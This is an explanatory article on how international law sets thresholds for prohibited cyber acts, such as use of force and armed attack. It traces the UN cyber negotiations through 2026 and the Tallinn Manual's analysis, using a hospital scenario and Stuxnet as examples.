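# Defining a Prohibited AI Act When States Cannot Agree on Thresholds

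## What is a prohibited act in international law, and what does a threshold do?

A prohibited act in international law is something that a treaty or customary rule forbids states to do. Customary rules come from settled practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. A threshold is the degree of harm, scale or capability at which a rule begins to apply. Governments have discussed at the United Nations since 1998 how international law applies to operations against computer networks. They agree that it applies, but not on how serious an operation must be to count as a "use of force" or an "armed attack", the two terms in the UN Charter on which the right to fight back depends. An agreement on artificial intelligence would raise the same difficulty, because its drafters would have to define the incidents, attacks or uses of a model that it covers.

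### The parts of a prohibition

The content of each prohibition comes from the treaty or custom behind it, not from the general law of state responsibility. Under the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Whether a breach also requires damage or intent to harm depends on the particular rule. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. A state that has promised by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches that obligation if it fails to enact it, even if no other state suffers a loss. A state can also be responsible for failing to act, as Albania was in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody.

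A prohibition therefore has up to five parts: an actor, some conduct, a target, a result, and an intent or purpose. *Cyber red flags*, by the think tank interface, quotes a sentence from the UN cyber talks that contains all five. A state (the actor) should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity (the conduct) that "intentionally damages" (intent and result) critical infrastructure (the target) or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. The sentence covers only activity contrary to the state's obligations under international law, so part of the question remains a legal one, and a government that thinks its operation is lawful can conclude that the sentence doesn't apply.

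A threshold can attach to any of these five elements. For the actor, it may be how tightly a state must control an armed group before the group's acts count as the state's own. For conduct, it may be repetition. Under the articles of the International Law Commission (2001), a series of acts can be wrongful together even if no single act is, and the breach occurs with the act that completes the wrong. For the target, it may be which infrastructure counts as "critical". For intent, it may range from knowing that harm is likely to having a settled purpose of causing it. Most argument is about the result, meaning how much damage or how long an outage, but a drafter who cannot settle that can sometimes rely on another element instead. For example, a ban on all operations against hospitals needs a definition of a hospital but no figure for damage.

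### The ladder of unlawful conduct

Hostile acts between states form a rough ladder, and each step changes what the injured state may do in reply.

| Act | What marks it out | What the injured state may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly act | Breaks no obligation | Lawful unfriendly acts in return |
| Breach of sovereignty (disputed) | Exercise of authority on another state's territory without consent | Also countermeasures, if the rule exists |
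| Prohibited intervention | Coercion over matters a state may decide freely | Also countermeasures |
| Use of force | Force contrary to Article 2(4) of the Charter | Also countermeasures, but on the majority view no armed self-defence |
| Armed attack | On the majority view, only the gravest force | Also self-defence under Article 51 |

Much of this comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, which had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations, and armed and trained the contra rebels. Nicaragua argued, among other things, that a treaty of friendship barred every unfriendly act between the two countries. The Court read the treaty more narrowly. Many unfriendly acts are lawful, and a state may always respond to them in kind, which lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001) gives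 as examples limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid, provided they breach no obligation to the target state.

Countermeasures go further because they are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which an injured state takes to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the harm. The Commission requires them to be non-forcible, proportionate and temporary, and the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. There must also have been an actual breach, and a state that wrongly concludes there was one may itself become the wrongdoer.

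That last condition is why the dispute over sovereignty matters in practice. Chatham House reviewed government positions up to 2019 and found that the United Kingdom recognised no separate ban on cyber activity based on sovereignty. In the British view, an intrusion below the level of intervention might be unfriendly but broke no law. The Netherlands and France took the opposite view, and France held that any unauthorised intrusion into French systems might be a violation. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) also treats sovereignty as a rule that states can violate. If the British are right, a French countermeasure against a minor intrusion would itself be illegal.

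The case law favours the French side on whether a rule exists. The Court has several times found breaches of sovereignty separately from any finding on force or intervention, for instance when Nicaragua dug channels on Costa Rican territory. The threshold for breaking the rule is much less clear. If every unauthorised entry into a foreign server is a violation, then intelligence services violate sovereignty constantly, mostly without legal complaint. Many lawyers therefore want to require a minimum level of harm, but they have not agreed whether physical damage, loss of function or the mere alteration of data should be enough. The European Union avoided the question in its cyber sanctions rules, which apply to attacks with a "significant effect" but do not specify whether such attacks breach sovereignty. The factors for assessing that effect include the disruption caused, the number of people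 affected, the money lost and the data stolen.

Intervention has a firmer definition, but it does not depend on the amount of damage. In the Nicaragua judgment, the Court confined it to matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and held that coercion is its essence. An operation that coerces a government on such a matter can therefore qualify even if it does little damage, and heavy damage without coercion may not be enough.

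The Court had to separate the gravest uses of force, which are armed attacks, from the rest. The United States said it was defending El Salvador, and a state may use force on another's behalf only if that other state has suffered an armed attack. The Court held that sending irregular bands across a border is an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. The Court gave no figure for scale or for effects. It also held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistics is not an armed attack, although it may be a use of force or an intervention.

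Governments have since applied the comparison to cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, reproduces Australia's 2020 position that states should compare a cyber operation with conventional military ones and consider its intended or reasonably expected consequences, both direct and indirect. Australia uses "scale and effects" to identify a use of force, which is a lower threshold than the one for which the Court used the phrase, and neither threshold is defined by a number.

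A victim of an armed attack may defend itself with necessary and proportionate force, and it must report its actions to the UN Security Council. Its allies may join in if it declares itself attacked and asks for their help. Where force falls between those lines, short of an armed attack, the Court ruled out an armed response by allies and declined to decide what the victim itself might do. According to CCDCOE's *Self defence*, the United States has consistently argued that any illegal use of force permits self-defence, while most commentators reserve that right for grave force, typically force that kills, injures or destroys. The American view lets a victim respond with force to minor armed attacks that most commentators would say do not permit it. It also gives states more occasions to use force lawfully on their own reading of events, and this seems the stronger consideration where the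 facts are as hard to establish as they are in a computer network.

### Rules, norms and duties to notify

Every step on the ladder above the unfriendly act depends on a binding rule. The UN cyber talks have also produced voluntary norms, including the sentence on critical infrastructure, which is why it uses "should not". A state that ignores a voluntary norm may face political consequences, but it has not breached an obligation, so other states gain no right to take countermeasures. States can disagree about whether a standard is binding. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, record that some states regard it as a legal duty for states not to knowingly let their territory be used for harmful cyber acts, while others would keep this as a voluntary norm.

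The talks have also worked by consensus, which in UN practice means that a text passes without a vote if no participating state formally objects. A government may dislike a sentence and still let it through, but a single objector can keep a sentence out. A consensus report can therefore contain much less than most participating states believe. For example, numerous states told the most recent working group that sovereignty is a binding rule, but others urged caution, and the claim did not achieve consensus. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that states did reach consensus on a milder statement that cyber conduct below the level of force may still be contrary to other principles of international law, including sovereignty and non-intervention.

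A duty to notify differs from a prohibition, as the law on sea mines shows. Under a 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state may lay mines off its own coast but must give notice. If it fails to give notice, it is responsible for that failure even though the mining was lawful. The United States could not lawfully mine Nicaragua's ports at all, and the International Court of Justice treated its failure to warn shipping as a further breach. A notification duty needs a trigger, an event that starts the duty whether or not anyone has acted unlawfully. States can in principle agree on a trigger while still disagreeing about whether anyone has broken the law.

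### A hospital, in three stages

Suppose one state's intelligence service breaks into the network of a large public hospital in another state. The two countries are at peace, and everyone accepts who did it, though that is hard to establish in practice.

On Monday the intruders encrypt the billing system. Invoices stop, but treatment continues. Lawyers would agree that this is not an armed attack, and very few would call it force. They would also agree that the injured state may expel diplomats or cut off aid. Whether it may also suspend a treaty obligation depends on the dispute over sovereignty, because there is probably a breach to respond to on the French view but none on the British view. If the intruders demand that the government abandon a foreign policy in exchange for the decryption key, the operation looks like coercion over a matter the state may decide freely, which would make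 it a prohibited intervention even though the damage is the same.

On Tuesday the hospital loses its patient records. Doctors cannot look up allergies or test results, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* starts from almost these facts and examines them under the law on sovereignty, intervention and force. Lawyers who require a minimum of harm before they find a breach of sovereignty now have more evidence of harm, since a public service has partly failed. No amount of harm affects the British objection, which concerns whether the rule exists. Lawyers now also disagree about whether force was used. Those who look for something like bomb damage will find none, but those who follow Australia and count indirect consequences may reason that people will foreseeably die when a hospital loses its records.

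Suppose a cyberattack stops a hospital's ventilators and patients die. Lawfare, an American legal publication, has asked which international rule would apply to such a death, and observed that the law seems to protect hospitals less in peacetime than in war, when medical facilities have their own comprehensive protection. Most lawyers who compare cyberattacks with conventional weapons would agree that this is a use of force, but they have little state practice to go on. In a position included in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, one government noted that no state was then known to have claimed that a cyberattack broke the ban on force.

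States also disagree about the last step, which is deciding when a cyber operation is an armed attack. CCDCOE says the only undoubted cases are cyber operations that seriously injure or kill "a number of persons" or do significant damage to property. That description presumably covers an operation that kills thirty people but might not cover one that kills a single person. The number of deaths would not matter to the United States if the operation was an illegal use of force. Cuba, Russia, Syria and others have urged extreme caution about applying self-defence to cyber operations at all, citing the lack of consensus that such an operation can be an armed attack.

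The case is harder if the intruders wanted only the billing system and their software spread to the ventilators by itself. State responsibility has no general requirement of intent, so the accident is not automatically an excuse. But Australia's test is based on consequences that were intended or reasonably expected, so if nobody could have expected the spread, the deaths might not make the operation a use of force.

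## What did the UN cyber talks agree, and where did they stop?

Eight UN groups have discussed cyber operations between states, and none agreed on how serious an operation must be to count as a use of force. The General Assembly took up the subject in 1998, with resolution 53/70. From 2004 it appointed Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), with officials from a limited number of states, and from 2019 it also ran Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), which any member state could join. Their texts usually use the term "ICTs", for information and communications technologies.

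| Group | Members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First GGE, from 2004 | 15 | No report |
| Second GGE, from 2009 | 15 | Report in 2010 |
| Third GGE, from 2012 | 15 | Report in 2013: the UN Charter applies |
| Fourth GGE, from 2014 | 20 | Report in 2015: eleven voluntary norms |
| Fifth GGE, from 2016 | 25 | No report |
| First OEWG, from 2019 | Open to all states | Report in March 2021 |
| Sixth GGE, from 2019 | 25 | Report later in 2021 |
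| Second OEWG, from 2021 | Open to all states | Final report in July 2025 |

Delerue's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* counts 38 states that sat in at least one of the first five expert groups, less than a fifth of the UN's membership. Only seven sat in all five: Germany, Belarus and the permanent members of the Security Council. Most governments took no part in drafting the wording until the working groups opened in 2019.

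### The Charter and the eleven norms

In 2013 the third GGE agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, "is applicable" to states' use of ICTs. It also said that sovereignty applies to such conduct, that states must meet their obligations over wrongful acts attributable to them, and that they must not use proxies to commit such acts. The group did not work out which operations would break which rule, so a government that accepted the report could still argue that any particular operation was lawful, though no longer that computer networks lie outside the law.

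The fourth GGE went further in 2015 and listed the principles it considered central. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, these were sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention. Self-defence and international humanitarian law, the law on how armed conflicts are fought, caused more trouble, and the experts referred to both without naming them. Western states wanted the report to mention self-defence against armed attacks by cyber means, but others refused. According to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), the experts compromised by recalling that the UN Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes the right of self-defence in Article 51. For humanitarian law, they noted its principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction "where applicable". CCDCOE's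 *Back to Square One* attributes part of the group's success to this indirect wording.

The 2015 report also contains the eleven voluntary norms, including the sentence on critical infrastructure. Under other norms, states should not target one another's computer emergency response teams, should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts, and should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. Drafters can avoid a threshold by naming a protected kind of target, as the norm on response teams does, so that nobody has to measure the damage first. Governments could accept such norms partly because breaking them has few consequences, and states later confirmed that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything that international law allows.

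### The breakdown of 2017

The General Assembly asked the fifth GGE to study how international law applies, which the earlier groups had mostly left open. Experts from 25 states met under a German diplomat, Karsten Geier, but their talks ended on 23 June 2017 without a report. Delerue traces the failure to paragraph 34 of the draft, on international law. The draft would have added three subjects to the 2015 list: the right of self-defence, international humanitarian law (this time by name), and a right to respond to internationally wrongful acts, which Just Security reads as a veiled reference to countermeasures.

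The American expert, Michele Markoff of the State Department, published *Explanation of Position* the same day. Markoff (2017) wrote that she had sought "clear and direct statements" on all three. In her view, states are less likely to enter a conflict by accident if they know in advance how others may lawfully respond to a cyber incident. She argued that a report that discussed peaceful settlement but left out lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor reassure other states that the victim's response had legal limits. She concluded that the governments holding out believed they were "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends". She offered no evidence for this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the Cuban and Russian statements, which, as Delerue points out, both reaffirmed that international law applies in general.

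Cuba also published a statement, in which its expert objected that the draft aimed to "establish equivalence between malicious use of ICTs and the concept of 'armed attack'". He said that applying humanitarian law would "legitimize a scenario of war", and Cuba wanted states to settle incidents through multilateral procedures instead of acting on their own. A Just Security article replied that very few cyber operations would ever amount to armed attacks, and that humanitarian law binds both sides in a war whether or not the war is lawful. Both replies are correct as law. But the article also describes the threshold for an armed attack as unsettled in the cyber context, so each state would have decided for itself when the right that the Americans wanted to name began.

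The evidence that Russia and China rejected the text is stronger for Russia than for China. A week after the talks broke down, Just Security wrote that both had "reportedly" rejected it. Russia's foreign ministry had published remarks by its envoy, Andrey Krutskikh, on 29 June, which Delerue describes as rejecting the application of self-defence, countermeasures and humanitarian law to cyberspace. Writing in 2018, Delerue found only reports that China had rejected the text, and no official Chinese statement.

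Krutskikh's public explanations are hard to reconcile. CCDCOE records him telling a Russian-language news site in Germany that the use of force is absolutely inadmissible, online as elsewhere, and that the group failed because of political polarisation. He also argued that reliable means of attribution should come before any system of countermeasures and self-defence. Yet in another interview he proposed to draw "an equation mark between cyber attacks and armed attacks in other domains". Cuba had accused the draft of making that same equivalence.

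In their published statements, the experts argued mainly about whether to name these bodies of law. They hardly discussed where the right of self-defence begins, although according to CCDCOE the Cuban expert complained that the draft set the threshold for armed conflict too low.

### Two reports in 2021

The General Assembly then ran two processes side by side, the first OEWG and the sixth GGE. The OEWG finished in March 2021 with a report in which all UN members reaffirmed that international law applies. The report contained less on law than the one the GGE produced soon afterwards, but any state could have blocked it and none did. The chair put the remaining disputes in a separate, non-binding summary, which recorded, among other things, that some questions about how the law applies had yet to be clarified.

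The sixth GGE got past one of the disputes of 2017. Its experts named international humanitarian law for the first time and noted that it applies only in armed conflict. They called for further study of "how and when" its principles apply to ICTs, and added that recalling those principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". That last clause was a response to Cuba's 2017 objection in almost the same words. As in 2015, self-defence was covered only implicitly, by the statement that the Charter applies in its entirety.

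The same group also published a compendium of national positions, in which 15 states set out how they thought the law applied. Such positions have since provided far more detail than the negotiated texts, because a government writing in its own name needs nobody's consent. They are usually a better source than any UN report on what a particular government counts as force. Gronke and Steinbrecher count 23 states with published positions when the second OEWG began in December 2021 and another 12 by the time it ended. The African Union and the European Union each issued a common position too, so the EU could tell the OEWG that more than a hundred states had expressed a view, alone or jointly.

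### The sentence on use of force

The second OEWG held eleven sessions under Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) draws on 3,210 statements by states and 198 working papers. States divided broadly into two groups on law. One large group held that existing law was sufficient and that states only needed to work out how it applied. Russia, China, Cuba, Iran and others wanted a new treaty to fill what they saw as gaps, and Russia and its co-sponsors submitted an outline of one. Brazil, Egypt and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two approaches.

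States disputed the threshold for force at the last session, in July 2025. The first draft of the final report, known as the zero draft, included a test for force, but the test was later removed. *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, by the digital diplomacy service Digital Watch, quotes the wording. A cyber operation could count as force if its "scale and effects are comparable" to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as force. Gronke and Steinbrecher name Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Finland among the states that asked for such language, and Israel and Russia among those that resisted it because views on the issue diverged. Digital Watch adds the EU, Italy, South Korea and Australia to the supporters, and Cuba and Iran to the opponents.

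The sentence contained no figure for deaths, money or hours of lost service. Its key phrase came from the Nicaragua judgment, and Australia had already used that phrase in its national position. The sentence concerned only the use of force and left open when an operation becomes an armed attack. In the hospital example, it would have supported calling the attack on the ventilators a use of force, since a bomb that killed the same patients would be one. It would have helped little with the lost patient records, because no conventional operation is obviously comparable. It would have put all UN members on record that a cyber operation can be a use of force because of its effects, whatever means the attacker used, but some governments would not accept that in a consensus text.

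The disagreement did not simply follow the split over a treaty. Israel was among the states that stressed that existing law was sufficient, yet it opposed a sentence that would have spelled out how that law applies. Brazil, which was open to new rules, supported the sentence.

### Paragraphs 41 and 42

States adopted the final report (UN OEWG, 2025) on 11 July 2025, and the UN later issued it as document A/80/257. Two paragraphs contain its substance on law. Paragraph 41 reaffirms sovereignty and sovereign equality, the duty to settle disputes peacefully, the ban on the threat or use of force, and the rule against intervention. It also notes that conduct below the level of force may still be contrary to other principles.

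States wrote in their text on intervention that they must not interfere in each other's internal affairs "including by means of ICTs", but for the rule on force they copied Article 2(4) of the Charter and added nothing about ICTs. They came closest to applying that rule to ICTs in their remark about conduct below the level of force, which implies that some cyber conduct might reach that level but gives no way to tell which.

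States made even less progress on sovereignty. In the final report they agreed that "State sovereignty and international norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to their ICT activities, which repeats the 2013 report almost exactly. Between the two reports, Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and Viet Nam were among the states that argued that sovereignty is itself a binding rule. Israel warned against using the group's reports to resolve that debate. The 2013 wording suits both sides because states can agree that a principle "applies" without deciding whether a state can breach it.

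Paragraph 42 notes that discussions had deepened and that states expressed views "without prejudice to their positions" on subjects including sovereignty, state responsibility, due diligence (what a state must do about harmful activity from its territory) and humanitarian law. It does not record what those views were. The report's section on law never uses the terms self-defence, armed attack or countermeasure. It even omits the 2015 formula that the Charter applies in its entirety. The report includes that formula only indirectly, because states reaffirmed the earlier GGE reports in another section.

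Human rights law appears only in a list of topics for discussion. On humanitarian law, several states asked the group to draw on a resolution about protecting civilians from ICT activities during armed conflict, which an international Red Cross conference had adopted by consensus in October 2024. Russia denied that this work had been consensual, and the reference to it was dropped. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, describes this as part of a trade in which one side lost its passages on humanitarian law and the other lost a reference to the proposed treaty. It overstates the losses when it complains that negotiators removed earlier language reaffirming that international law applies, because the adopted text still contains such language in paragraphs 5 and 39. The text also keeps open the possibility of new binding obligations, in a clause qualified by "if appropriate".

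### Terms and targets

Many of the states that wanted a treaty also wanted a glossary. Russia, Syria and Iran proposed one at different sessions, with agreed terms that would have the same meaning across UN documents. The final report instead encouraged states to voluntarily share their national views on "technical ICT terms and terminologies". Sharing these views can warn one government that another means something different by the same word, but it does not produce a shared definition. It also covers technical vocabulary, while the hardest terms in the dispute are legal. Russia and Iran asked for agreed terms in general, but they also asked to delete the one draft sentence that would have explained when an operation counts as force.

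States did not define the protected targets either. An earlier draft of the final report named sectors of critical infrastructure. Russia objected that singling out sectors such as health care, energy and finance would imply that one scheme fits every country, and Ghana and Fiji stressed that each state must decide for itself what is critical. The adopted text drops the list and leaves the choice to each state. This considerably weakens the norm on critical infrastructure, because an attacker may not know which systems the victim considers critical, and the victim can expand the category after an incident.

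The United States also raised pre-positioning, the planting of malicious software inside another country's infrastructure for possible later use, but states did not reach consensus on mentioning it. Pre-positioning is hard to judge by any test based on effects, because there may be no damage to assess until somebody activates the software.

The final report lists artificial intelligence among the threats. States noted that large language models and other generative models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including through AI-written malware, and stressed the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure. They attached no rule to these observations. During the talks, the United States and Israel had warned against focusing too much on the risks of new technology, and the EU did not want to duplicate work on AI under way elsewhere.

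### The contact directory

The talks made more progress on arrangements that do not depend on a legal judgment. On 9 May 2024 the UN opened a global directory of points of contact, which lists officials whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. The UN Secretariat tests it every six months with a "ping", a message to check that the contacts respond. The directory is one of eight voluntary measures the group endorsed to build confidence between states. In March 2025 the chair ran a simulation exercise over four days, and the group asked in its final report that the UN's disarmament office hold such exercises regularly.

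A government can use the directory without alleging that anyone broke the law or knowing who was responsible. It can report that a power company's network is behaving strangely and that the traffic seems to come from another country, and ask that country for help. States recorded in 2025 that technical requests through the directory should be "factual and objective in nature". If a government first had to claim a use of force, the two sides would argue about the UN Charter before exchanging any facts.

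The directory is also voluntary, and no event triggers a duty to notify. In July 2025, states that had not nominated a contact were still being urged to do so. The Secretariat drafted a template for messages, but states agreed only to keep discussing it as a voluntary tool. They also proposed to study how such measures could help in "severe" incidents affecting critical infrastructure, but did not define "severe". That omission does little harm in a voluntary directory, but a binding duty to report severe incidents would need a definition.

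### The Global Mechanism

The other main result was a permanent forum, known as the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. Its full name is 25 words long because it combines rival proposals from France and Russia. According to GPD (2026), a digital policy organisation, the forum works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference, and it meets for two separate weeks each year, once in plenary and once in thematic groups. States no longer have to negotiate a new mandate each time a temporary group's mandate expires, but the forum still decides by consensus, as those groups did.

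No thematic group is devoted to international law. Gafoor's first draft proposed three groups, including one on how international law applies. Many African and Latin American states supported that group, and Switzerland and Thailand also saw value in it. The United States objected that some governments had said they would use it to pursue new binding obligations. The EU argued that law should be part of every discussion rather than confined to one group, and China thought the group would upset the balance between law and voluntary norms. Egypt replied that any recommendation would need consensus, so states had nothing to fear from the discussion. The second revision of the draft had only two groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build their capacities. Brazil warned that legal experts would struggle to participate meaningfully in a group with such a broad mandate.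 States can still create temporary groups on particular subjects, but only by consensus.

The Mechanism held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 and elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, as chair for 2026 and 2027. Russia did not oppose her but complained that nobody had authorised the written procedure used beforehand to approve her candidacy, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

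The first substantive plenary then ran from 20 to 24 July. States adopted the agenda for both years without objection, and López confirmed the four co-facilitators of the thematic groups. According to *GM summaries* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, states discussed international law on 22 July, the same day as a dialogue with outside organisations and the start of the debate on confidence-building. The positions were familiar. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements and changes to the contact directory, as namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports from the Russian side. CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* reports that the EU called for states to put the existing confidence-building measures into practice early.

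UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the thematic groups for 7 to 11 December 2026. The group on security challenges is to begin with emerging threats and the effects of new technology.

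## What did the Tallinn Manual experts settle, and where did they split?

In the Tallinn Manual, independent experts restate the international law on cyber operations. They took up several questions that governments left open at the UN, including when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. They agreed fairly easily about operations that kill people or wreck equipment. Most cyber operations do neither, and the experts split over many of these.

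### Authors, rules and commentary

CCDCOE invited a first group of experts in 2009, two years after a series of cyber operations against Estonia. The group's 2013 manual covered force and armed conflict. A second group of nineteen then wrote rules for peacetime, and the 2017 edition combined the two sets. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor who directed both projects, explains in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that each group is responsible only for its own part. Rules 68 (the ban on force), 69 (the definition of force), 71 (self-defence) and 92 (attacks in wartime) therefore represent the first group's views, while Rules 4 (sovereignty) and 66 (intervention) come from the second group.

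A rule was adopted only if every member agreed that its wording reflected existing law. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross joined the discussions but could not block a text. The experts recorded their disagreements in a commentary below each rule. Jensen, who sat in both groups of experts, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* how to read the commentary. "Some of the experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" means one or two. Where the experts "acknowledged a view", none of them held it.

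Unanimity leads drafters to use general wording, as consensus does at the UN. Rule 4, for example, prohibits a state from violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, but only the commentary explains what might count as a violation. The commentary also makes the manual more useful than the UN reports, because in it the experts recorded their competing positions and roughly how many of them held each one.

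No state has to follow the manual. The experts took part in a personal capacity, and neither NATO nor any government adopted the text. The experts meant to describe the law as of June 2016 and avoided proposing new law. Where a rule describes customary law correctly, the custom itself binds states. The experts' unanimity doesn't make a rule binding if they got the custom wrong.

### Eight factors for judging force

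Under Rule 68, a cyber operation is unlawful if it amounts to a threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as one. In 2025, states removed a sentence almost identical to Rule 69 from the draft UN report.

The first group of experts concluded in *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) that acts are "unambiguously" uses of force if they injure or kill people, or damage or destroy objects. The experts also adapted the Nicaragua judgment's finding on armed rebels, so that a state uses force if it gives an organised group malware, and the training to use it, for attacks on another state. Most of them thought that merely sheltering such a group was usually not a use of force.

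For less clear cases, the experts borrowed a method that Schmitt had proposed in 1999. It lists eight factors likely to influence governments when they decide whether to call an operation a use of force. The experts stressed that these "are not formal legal criteria". The factors are meant to help a government that is planning an operation, or has just suffered one, predict what other states will say about it.

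Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, is the usual test case. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed. Press reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

| Factor | What a government would ask | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm did people, property or vital national interests suffer? | Physical damage, by outside estimates to about a thousand centrifuges, but no known deaths |
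| Immediacy | How soon did the effects appear? | Slowly, over months |
| Directness | How close is the link between the act and the harm? | Very close, because the program itself sent the damaging commands |
| Invasiveness | How far did the operation intrude into secure systems? | Very far, into a guarded plant whose control systems had no internet connection |
| Measurability | Can anyone quantify the effects? | Roughly, by counting the centrifuges that Iran replaced |
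| Military character | Was there a link to military operations? | Uncertain, since no open military operation accompanied it |
| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | Probably closely, but without official confirmation |
| Presumptive legality | Does the law normally permit this kind of act, as it does propaganda or spying? | No, because sabotage of equipment is not such a category |

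Most of the factors point towards force, but under the first factor, physical harm above a trivial level is sufficient by itself. On the experts' test, Stuxnet was therefore a use of force once it had broken the centrifuges.

The other seven factors matter when an operation causes no physical damage, but they give much less guidance. The experts called severity the most significant factor but gave no weights. They thought it unlikely that governments would treat a temporary denial of service as force, however invasive it was. They also thought some governments might apply the term to a massive operation that crippled an economy, even though economic pressure is normally lawful. Two governments could apply the same list in good faith and disagree. Some of the factors also favour an attacker who hides well, because a victim that cannot trace the operation to a state or measure its effects has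 a weaker case for calling it force. The list isn't exhaustive, and the experts added that governments might also consider political tension, the attacker's record or whether the target was critical infrastructure.

Some governments have since accepted that a cyber operation can be a use of force without causing physical damage. CCDCOE names France and the Netherlands, whose criteria include how serious and far-reaching the consequences are, whether the operation is military in nature, how deeply it intrudes and what it targets. Several of these criteria overlap with the eight factors.

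### When force becomes an armed attack

Rule 71 allows a state to defend itself against a cyber operation that reaches the level of an armed attack, which again depends on scale and effects. The first group agreed unanimously that a cyber operation can reach that level without bombs or troops. They reasoned from chemical and biological weapons, which need not explode to count as means of armed attack. They also agreed to count every reasonably foreseeable consequence among the effects. If someone sabotages a water purification plant, illness among people who drink the water counts as well as damage to the plant.

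The experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. In Schmitt's 2013 edition, only "some members" thought it was, and even they allowed that it might have been lawful as self-defence against an imminent attack. The split is hard to explain, because the same commentary records agreement that any use of force that damages or destroys property has sufficient scale and effects, and Stuxnet destroyed property. A remark under the rule on force adds that the harm must be "significant", so the doubters may have thought the damage at Natanz too small, though nobody specified how many centrifuges would have been enough.

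Iran could lawfully have answered an armed attack with force, but a lesser use of force only with countermeasures. Under the American view, which removes that distinction, Iran would have had a right to respond with force against the United States if the press reports are correct and the operation had no lawful justification.

The experts split more openly over economic harm without destruction. They considered a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange. Some were not convinced that financial loss counts as damage when deciding whether an armed attack has occurred. Others were ready to call the crash an armed attack because its effects would be catastrophic. Their reasoning would also cover an operation that severely disrupted a country's critical infrastructure without physically damaging it. The two groups differed over which kinds of harm count, so a better estimate of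 the losses would not have resolved the disagreement.

The experts agreed more easily on whether several small operations could be counted together. If the same attacker, or attackers acting in concert, carried out related incidents that together reached the necessary scale, the experts saw grounds for treating them as one armed attack. Lawyers call this the "pin-prick" theory. It prevents an attacker from staying below the threshold by dividing a large operation into smaller ones, but the victim needs convincing evidence that the incidents are related, and tracing many intrusions is harder than tracing one.

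A majority also held that intent is irrelevant. Their example was a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to the victim's computer systems. They would have treated the accidental spread to the hospital's ventilators the same way, whereas under Australia's test it might not count as force. Even on the majority's view, force in self-defence must be necessary, and the victim has little left to defend against if the accident is over and the other state is helping to repair the damage.

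As of 2012, the experts knew of no cyber incident that the international community had clearly and publicly called an armed attack. They agreed that the 2007 operations against Estonia were not an armed attack, although many called them "cyber war" at the time.

### Broken machines, lost data and the law of war

Once a war has begun, "attack" has a different meaning from "armed attack." International humanitarian law forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects, and it requires commanders to take precautions and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Rule 92 defines a cyber attack for these purposes as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. A government can consistently want a broad reading of Rule 92, which would further restrict what states may do to civilians, and a narrow reading of "armed attack," because a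 broad one would give states more occasions to use force.

The experts judged whether an operation was an attack by its consequences, as they had for armed attack. Opening a dam by hacking its controls is an attack if the water destroys houses downstream, even if the controls survive. An operation that a firewall stops is still an attack if it would otherwise have caused such harm. The experts compared dormant malware to a land mine and reasoned that planting it is already an attack if the intended harm is serious enough. Some disagreed and would not have called it an attack until the malware activated.

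The experts argued longest over whether loss of function without physical damage counts as damage. Suppose an operation shuts down the computers that control an electricity grid. Some experts thought that interfering with an object's function was never damage. Most thought it was if restoring the grid required replacing physical parts, but they split over whether it was if engineers only had to reinstall the operating system. A few also counted operations that only forced the victim to restore data, because they thought an object that no longer works is damaged however the attacker disabled it.

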